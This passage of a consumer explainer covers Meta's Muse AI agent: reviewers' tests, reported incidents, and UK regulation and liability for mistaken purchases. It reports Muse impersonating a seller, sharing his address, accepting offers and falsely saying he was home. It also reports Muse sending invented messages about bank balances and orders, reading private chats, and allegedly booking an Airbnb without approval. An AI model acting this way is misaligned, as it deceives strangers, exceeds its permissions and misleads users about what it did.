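PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* covers three smaller errands: buying more toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's and reserving a table through Resy. Muse struggled with all three, partly because each needed so much time and access. Amazon and Resy object to automated agents, so Muse's trouble with those two errands may reflect the companies' policies more than its abilities. The pizza order, which Muse also needed help with, was a fairer test.

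The widest range of household tasks comes from an unnamed writer's test, which The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) describes:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn a cluttered inbox into a daily digest | Worked |
| Look for waste in credit card statements | Found an unused subscription |
| Review heart rate data | Suggested better sleep |
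| Organise a party at a trampoline park | Failed, because it needed too much human judgement |
| Complete a school signup form | Failed at a Google login |
| Follow a Girl Scouts discussion | Failed, because the discussion was in WhatsApp |
| Renew a Girl Scouts membership | Failed when the payment page timed out |
| Book an annual medical check-up | Failed at an insurance check |
| Time a regular cookie order to a menstrual cycle | Failed, because period-tracking apps don't connect to Muse |

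Muse succeeded at three of the nine tasks. In all three, it only had to process information the writer had already given it. Most of the failures came when it had to get into another company's website or app.

The subscription result is mildly encouraging for household bills, although finding an unused subscription is easier than comparing energy tariffs. The WhatsApp result is bad news for parents who make school arrangements in a group chat. British users can talk to Muse inside WhatsApp, but it may not be able to read their other chats there.

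One good sign at the checkout was that Muse, while preparing the cookie order, detected that it was adding same-day delivery fees the writer didn't want.

### The favourable reviews

In *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Android Authority, 6 October 2026), Stephen Radochia called Muse "actually pretty good". Radochia had been slow to warm to AI but liked that Muse put new users at ease and didn't require them to learn to write good prompts. The review recommends Muse as the first thing for people new to AI to try. A day earlier, The Week's *Muse* (2026) called it a "genuinely impressive" helper.

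Two other writers were even more enthusiastic. In Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, the tester was amazed at how well Muse handled all ten. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* predicts that personal agents will probably change the world.

These reviews conflict with the critical ones less than they seem to, because the same person could reasonably love Muse for reminders and trip alerts but give up on it for hotel bookings. Booking a hotel is harder because Muse has to get through a website that someone else controls and complete a payment, whereas for a reminder or alert it only has to keep track of some information and message its user.

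### The keyboard sale in Toronto

In the Marketplace case from late September, the person who lost most was not using Muse. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on the Guardian's report.

Muse arranged to sell a keyboard listed by Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, without his knowledge. When a buyer asked whether the keyboard was still available, Muse immediately replied as Robb that it was, then agreed a price and sent Robb's address. The buyer arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter, and Muse told him that Robb was there. Nobody came out, and the buyer gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology, also written as if by Robb.

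Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. He also complained that Muse had accepted very low offers without asking him. The standing message setting that EconoTimes reported could explain why he saw no approval prompts.

That setting doesn't explain why Muse told the buyer that Robb was at home. Muse made that up, and narrower permissions would have prevented it only by blocking the conversation. A user who lets Muse reply to strangers is therefore trusting it to tell the truth as well as to stay within its permissions.

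### The Reuters investigation

On 18 November, six days before the UK launch, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described more than two dozen internal Meta posts about unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse.

Some posts were about shopping. Muse gave employees made-up information about purchases and messaged them about orders they hadn't placed. Other employees received career advice they hadn't asked for, or messages about a childcare request they hadn't made.

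One employee had been using Muse for fishing weather and tide times. Muse added, without being asked, that he had $2,722.58 in one bank account and $5,899.57 in another. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared the balances belonged to someone else.

Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was giving people other users' data or inventing it. An invented balance is confusing, but another user's real balance would mean that the separation between users' virtual computers had failed.

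There is some evidence that Muse invented the messages. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports how a member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained the problem to colleagues in early November. According to the employee, built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and it appeared to respond by hallucinating messages, or presenting false information as fact. The employee added that these messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Some gave people updates on their Bitcoin balances, according to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026).

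This explanation is plausible, because a language model can produce a balance exact to the cent as easily as a round number. But it came from inside the company, and outsiders can't check it, because Meta would have to compare the balances with the accounts that other users had connected.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the Reuters examples "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. His wording leaves open the possibility that some had another cause. According to Ma, Meta also told *Fortune* that employees use different versions of Muse, with some functions that aren't available to the public. This is a fair point, since test versions usually have more faults than finished ones.

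If Muse hallucinates and tells someone it has ordered proving baskets for their aunt, they may not find out until Christmas that the present isn't coming. The shop's confirmation email is much better evidence of an order than a message from Muse.

### The dispute over private messages

Another employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She hadn't knowingly given Muse access. End-to-end encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it can't hide the message from software that has permission to read what appears on the recipient's device.

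Reuters tried to reproduce this with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. On an Android phone and a Mac, Muse could get message text without a connector, using general device permissions from its initial setup. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

Meta says users agree to this access. Its spokesperson told *Fortune* that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must confirm their choice in a settings screen. But one of the employees had found that Muse had notification access on Android by default. The staff version may have differed from the public one, or he may have allowed the access during setup without noticing.

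Even if everyone did tap Allow, many probably didn't realise that the permission covered private conversations in other apps. The list of connectors in Muse's settings therefore doesn't show everything Muse can read. A British user who wants to stop it reading their messages would also need to check the permissions that their phone or computer gives it. Using Muse only through its website should avoid most of these device permissions.

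### The BBC's week with Muse

The BBC's technology editor used Muse for a week before the UK launch and found it "helpful but awkward", according to KBY Technologies. Muse helped run the editor's life, but the editor was uneasy about giving it access to their personal email, calendar and phone messages, and didn't connect any work accounts.

In the clearest result on travel, Muse found a train but left the booking to the editor, who had to open their usual app, find the same train and pay.

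Other parts of the test are a reason to be careful about loosening the settings to reduce Muse's constant approval requests. Muse wrote message replies that the editor found embarrassing, and it sometimes got stuck in a loop of "okay" and "thank you". Approval requests let the user catch such replies before Muse sends them.

The editor also received prompts they hadn't asked for and suspected that Meta had designed them to keep people using Muse. What Meta's employee told colleagues supports this suspicion, since he described built-in prompts for engaging users between sessions. Paul reported Meta's disclosure that around a quarter of people with Muse accounts return to it each day, some of them presumably to answer a message that Muse sent first.

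A hands-on article by a different Bell, Jonathan Bell (2026), followed on 28 November, four days after the launch. *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, published in the design magazine *Wallpaper\**, covers what Muse can do. The magazine introduced it by calling this new kind of AI "more immersive and intrusive".

### What Meta has changed

Meta's first known response to a security problem came in September, when it strengthened the safety warning in Muse after a vulnerability was found, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta had initially classed the problem as SEV-2, its third-highest severity level. A clearer warning can help users decide what to connect, but it doesn't fix the vulnerability by itself.

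In November, Roberts said that Meta had addressed many of the hallucinated messages, but didn't explain how. Meta doesn't seem to have removed unprompted messages altogether, since the BBC's editor was still getting them shortly before the UK launch. The fix may have made the messages more accurate or kept them away from subjects such as banking. Nobody outside Meta has published a test that compared the messages before and after the change, so its effect is unknown.

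An *Inc.* columnist alleged that Muse had read private chats from the Messages app on his Mac. Meta defended its permission screens, while Apple gave people more control over how agents use their data in the week of the Reuters report.

Some companies prefer to keep agents out. Ma reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has said the bank won't let agents access accounts and act on customers' behalf.

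### Has Muse bought anything without approval?

In an internal post that Reuters reviewed, a Meta employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to Constantin. If that is accurate, Muse broke the separate-approval rule that GeekRadar reported at the UK launch.

The post is a serious but unproven allegation. The coverage includes no receipt, activity log or account of how Muse paid. The employee may have been using a test version, or may have approved something earlier without realising it covered the booking.

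One possible explanation is that the employee had a card saved in their Airbnb account. Link's fingerprint or passkey check protects only payments that go through Link. If Muse signs in to a website where the customer's card is already saved, it may only need to press the "Book" button, and Meta's approval prompt would be the only safeguard. Users can guard against this by deleting saved cards from any account they connect to Muse.

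None of the other cases is a clear example of an unapproved purchase:

- **The Marriott rooms:** the reporter wanted one room and got two. Muse may have repeated a payment that the reporter had approved, or the reporter may have approved a second attempt after the false error message.
- **The orders that employees hadn't placed:** Muse sent messages about these orders, but Reuters didn't report that anyone had paid for them.
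- **The keyboard:** Muse agreed to sell something without asking, so Robb stood to receive money instead of spending it.

### Why these reports don't give a failure rate

A single good report is enough to show that a failure can happen. But none of these sources includes the number of times Muse did the same job correctly, so they can't be used to work out how often it fails.

The failure rate implied by the posts Reuters saw depends on how many tasks employees gave Muse. Suppose there were 25 posts over ten weeks and each described one failed task. If 200 employees each gave Muse five tasks a week, that would be 10,000 tasks and one reported failure in 400. If 5,000 employees did the same, it would be one in 10,000. Both staff numbers are invented, and the true rate could be higher than either calculation suggests, because people don't report every problem and Reuters may not have seen every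 post.

Meta's phrase "isolated incidents" has the same weakness. If one in 10,000 Muse accounts had a serious problem, that would still be 1,000 accounts out of 10 million.

Favourable reviews can't rule out rare failures either. If Muse skipped the approval prompt on one purchase in 20, which would be a terrible record, a reviewer who made ten purchases would still have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing the prompt every time and could then write that it always works. Most of the reviewers made far fewer than ten purchases, if they made any.

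The results also depend on which tasks people try. A reviewer who asks for reminders will probably write a more favourable article than one who tries to renew a membership on a slow website. People are also more likely to post about a stranger's bank balance than about a grocery order that arrived on time.

A useful test would give Muse the same few hundred purchases at British shops, with the correct product, size, address and total written down in advance. Testers would count wrong orders, duplicate payments and missing prompts separately. They would need to repeat the test after each major update, because Meta can change the model or prompts at any time.

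## UK regulators and liability for a mistaken purchase

Parliament hasn't passed a law on AI shopping agents. If Muse orders the wrong thing, the user has to rely on general rules about shops, card payments and unfair contract terms. These give users strong rights against the shop and reasonable ones against their bank or card company, but it is much less certain that they could recover anything from Meta.

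### What the regulators have published

The CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom work together on AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They asked for views in autumn 2025 and published a discussion paper in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. Financial Institutions News reported that all four agree that agents fall under existing rules.

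On 30 October, UK regulators warned in a joint statement, quoted by Ingham, that agents could "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". They then wrote to ministers on 16 November. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score* the regulators' complaint that some companies had not approached them early or openly enough.

None of these documents gives shoppers a new right. Nor does the CMA's 2026 guidance for businesses that use AI agents, which only explains how existing consumer law applies to them. But that law is binding, and under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it, without going to court first.

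In its launch-day statement, the CMA (2026) wrote that a company must present its agent in a way that matches how it works in practice, and must explain the risks at signup and during use. The CMA is still in talks with Meta and plans to review how Muse behaves, so its early involvement doesn't amount to approval.

The FCA published its expectations the same day, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA asks banks and payment firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. The liability question matters most to Muse users, and the FCA has so far left firms to answer it.

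The FCA also warned technology companies that they may need its authorisation if their agents provide payment services, arrange credit or give financial advice. Meta probably doesn't need authorisation when Muse buys boots through Link, since Stripe handles the payment, but it might if Muse finds the user a loan to pay for them. The FCA's Consumer Duty, a binding rule that requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, applies to the user's bank but not to Meta, unless Meta does something that needs authorisation.

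New rules look unlikely for now. The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI, and its Mills Review of AI in personal finance made seven priority recommendations but proposed no AI-specific regulation, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Courts and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, will probably have to decide questions that existing rules don't answer.

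### Data protection and Meta's promises

The ICO began with the companies that build AI models. In October it announced that ten developers, including Meta, had made or promised changes, such as explaining more clearly how they train models on personal information. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, adds that the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a model already trained on them is still an open problem.

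On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence about agents. It closed on 20 November, four days before Muse arrived, so any resulting guidance will come after people have connected their inboxes to Muse.

At the launch, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the scheme will let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. Meta could presumably leave the scheme, but UK data protection law would still apply. The maximum fine for breaching that law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

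The ICO and CMA jointly advise consumers to weigh up the benefits and risks before using an agent, because mistakes can grow when it acts alone. The regulators have also set up a form to collect evidence of people's experiences with Muse, but anyone who wants their money back still has to contact the shop or bank.

Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, let users opt out of model training and keep their information on their own virtual computer. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), published in October, seems at odds with the last promise. It described internal instructions under which Muse maps users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Data protection law doesn't cover properly anonymous information, but if someone could still work out whom an insight is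 about, it remains personal data and Meta's duties continue. The report predates the UK launch, and Meta may have changed the instructions since.

People who have never used Muse also have rights over their personal data. The law exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal reasons, so a parent who connects an inbox isn't regulated as a business, but the exemption doesn't cover Meta. Another parent whose phone number is in that inbox can ask Meta what data it holds about them, object to Meta using it, and claim compensation if a breach harms them.

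### Muse buys the wrong item after approval

If Muse orders running shoes in a US 7 instead of a UK 7 and the user approves the order without noticing, the shop doesn't break the contract by sending the US 7. English law would most likely treat Muse as the user's tool, and a buyer can't escape a contract because of their own mistake unless the seller knew or should have known about it.

The best remedy is the right to cancel under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. Someone who buys online from a business can normally cancel without giving a reason until 14 days after delivery. If shoes arrive on 22 December, the last day to cancel is 5 January. If a present is sent straight to an aunt, the 14 days start when she receives it.

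The buyer then has another 14 days to send the goods back. The shop must refund the price and the cost of its standard delivery within 14 days of receiving the goods or proof of postage, whichever comes first. The buyer usually pays for the return, so Muse's mistake costs them that amount plus any extra charge for faster delivery.

Several things on a Christmas list are exempt:

- personalised goods, such as an engraved watch
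- food that goes off quickly
- sealed cosmetics and similar items that the buyer has opened, if they are unsuitable for return on hygiene grounds
- hotel rooms, car hire and event tickets for particular dates

This right also doesn't apply to flights, train tickets, package holidays or private sales, including many on Facebook Marketplace. A travel company's own terms may still allow changes. If Muse books a £118 flight for the wrong weekend, the user could lose the whole fare and would have only Meta left to claim from.

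Buyers lose their right to cancel a download once it starts, provided they expressly agreed to this first, usually by ticking a box. The regulations don't specify whether a user has expressly agreed if Muse ticks the box and the user never reads the wording. The user could argue that they haven't, and a shop would reply that it can't tell who is operating the browser.

### The seller sends faulty goods

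If the shoes arrive with a split sole, the shop is responsible under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and Muse's involvement makes no difference. The goods must be of satisfactory quality, match their description and suit any purpose the buyer told the seller about. The buyer normally has 30 days to reject them for a full refund, including reasonable return costs. After that, the shop usually gets one chance to repair or replace them. If the fault appears within six months, the shop is responsible unless it can prove the fault was not there at delivery.

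The shop doesn't necessarily know what the user told Muse, though. Suppose the user asked for shoes for running on muddy hills, and Muse bought a pair meant for roads. The buyer can't complain that the shoes are unsuitable for muddy hills, because nobody told the shop that was what they were for. Similarly, a buyer can cancel over a missed delivery date if they told the shop beforehand that the date was essential, but a deadline mentioned only to Muse may not count.

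A buyer who pays by credit card may also be able to claim from the card company, which matters most if the shop goes bust. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company shares liability when a seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. These limits apply to each item, so two £60 jumpers in the same order don't qualify. Section 75 doesn't cover a wrong size that Muse ordered, because the seller did nothing wrong.

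Chargeback has no £100 minimum and also works for debit cards. The buyer's bank asks the shop's bank to return the money, for example because the goods never came or were faulty. Chargeback is a procedure under the card networks' rules, not a legal right, and the shop can contest it. Buyers usually have about 120 days to claim.

Both protections may depend on how Muse pays:

| Payment with a credit card | Section 75 | Chargeback |
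|---|---|---|
| **Card entered or saved at the shop** | Should apply | Through the card company |
| **Link, at a shop that accepts it** | Probably applies | Through the card company |
| **Link's single-use virtual card** | Doubtful | Possibly through Link |

Section 75 requires an arrangement between the card company and the seller. A virtual number issued by the user's own credit card company doesn't affect that arrangement, because it belongs to the same account. Link's virtual card seems to be a separate card that Link issues, so the credit card company could argue that it paid Link and had no arrangement with the seller.

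The buyer could reply that Link is just another company passing on the payment. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2006 that section 75 can still apply when another company processes payments between the card company and the shop. But a processor that collects money for a shop isn't quite the same as a wallet that issues a second card. Until an ombudsman or court decides the point, someone using a credit card for an item over £100 would do better to take over the browser and enter the real card themselves. Link's own purchase protections probably won't cover a UK buyer, because the contract limits them to US residents.

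### A payment without approval

If money leaves an account without the customer's consent, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the bank to refund it by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment promptly and within 13 months. For most online purchases, carelessness doesn't make the customer liable. Section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act gives similar protection when someone misuses a credit card.

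The bank has to show that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used the card isn't enough by itself. If the customer approved a Link request with a fingerprint, the bank will have good evidence that they authorised the payment. If Muse then paid for the same room twice, the second payment would need its own consent.

Liability is much harder to judge when the card is saved in a shop account. Suppose Muse presses "Book" on a £300 stay without showing a prompt, as one Meta employee alleged. The bank could argue that the customer gave Muse the login and must accept what Muse did with it. The customer could answer that Meta's rule limited Muse to purchases the customer had approved, and that they never approved this one.

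The customer's argument seems stronger, because consent under the regulations has to relate to the payment and take the form agreed with the bank. But Parliament wrote these rules with human thieves and helpers in mind. Section 83, for example, depends on whether another "person" was acting as the customer's agent, and Muse isn't a person. A customer whose bank refuses to pay can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

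The customer would also have a good argument against Meta. Under the Consumer Rights Act, what a business tells a customer about its service becomes part of the contract if the customer took it into account when signing up. Someone who joined because Meta promised separate approval for every purchase could therefore argue that Meta broke the contract by not showing a prompt. They couldn't recover the same £300 from both Meta and the bank.

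### Muse misstates what the user is approving

Suppose Muse finds a hotel room in York for £240. The approval prompt lists free cancellation, but the hotel's page lists the room as non-refundable. The user approves the purchase, falls ill and can't get the money back.

The hotel displayed the correct terms, so it probably isn't liable. The bank took a payment that the user approved for the right amount. Section 75 and chargeback don't apply either, since the hotel kept its side of the contract, and the 14-day right to cancel excludes hotel stays. If the hotel's page had contained the error, the user could have claimed against the hotel, so a screenshot of the page is as important as one of the prompt.

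The remaining possible claim is against Meta. A business that supplies a service under a consumer contract must use reasonable care and skill. The user would argue that software fails this standard if it reports "free cancellation" from a page marked non-refundable. Meta would point to its warning that Muse makes mistakes and to the browser view, where the user could have read the page. One error doesn't prove a lack of care, because careful people sometimes misread pages. Evidence that Muse often made this mistake and that Meta knew would make the claim much stronger.

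In the nearest well-known case, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misdescribed the rules for bereavement fares. The decision suggests that a company will struggle to avoid responsibility for what its software tells a customer. However, it doesn't bind UK courts, and the chatbot belonged to the seller, whereas Muse belongs to neither the hotel nor the guest.

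Free users face another obstacle, because a contract normally requires each side to give something of value. Subscribers pay, while free users provide Meta with data and the chance of a transaction fee. That might be enough, but UK law is unclear on this.

### How far Meta can make users responsible

Six days before the UK launch, Paul reported that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions. Meta has since made its terms fairer for UK consumers after talks with the CMA, but the regulator didn't name the clauses that changed. It is therefore unclear whether the UK terms still include the reported clause, or whether it means the same as in the American version.

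A clause like this would be reasonable if it meant only that users must honour orders they approve. A shop needs to know that somebody will pay for the shoes, and the general law already suggests that the user who approved the order must do so.

A term that stopped users from claiming against Meta for Muse's faults would be much harder to defend. The Consumer Rights Act doesn't let a business exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. Meta might be able to cap what it owes at the price of the subscription, but the cap would also have to be fair, and it could leave someone who had lost £240 with a refund of only one month's fee.

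An unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides to the consumer's disadvantage. This test also covers notices outside a contract, so Meta couldn't avoid it by arguing that free users have no contract. Choosing foreign law wouldn't help Meta either if the contract had a close connection with the UK.

Meta's best defence is the approval prompt, since a user who can check and refuse an order has some control over the result. This defence works when the prompt plainly shows a wrong address, especially one the user typed in, but works badly when the prompt misleads the user with an invented cancellation policy. The CMA wrote that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works, and that terms "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies".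 A court could reasonably enforce Meta's term only for mistakes the user could see.

The clause would be weakest if it also made users reimburse Meta for other people's claims. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Muse told a buyer, without any basis, that the seller was at home. If that buyer sued Meta over the wasted journey, Meta would find it very hard to justify making the seller, who never saw the message, cover the claim.
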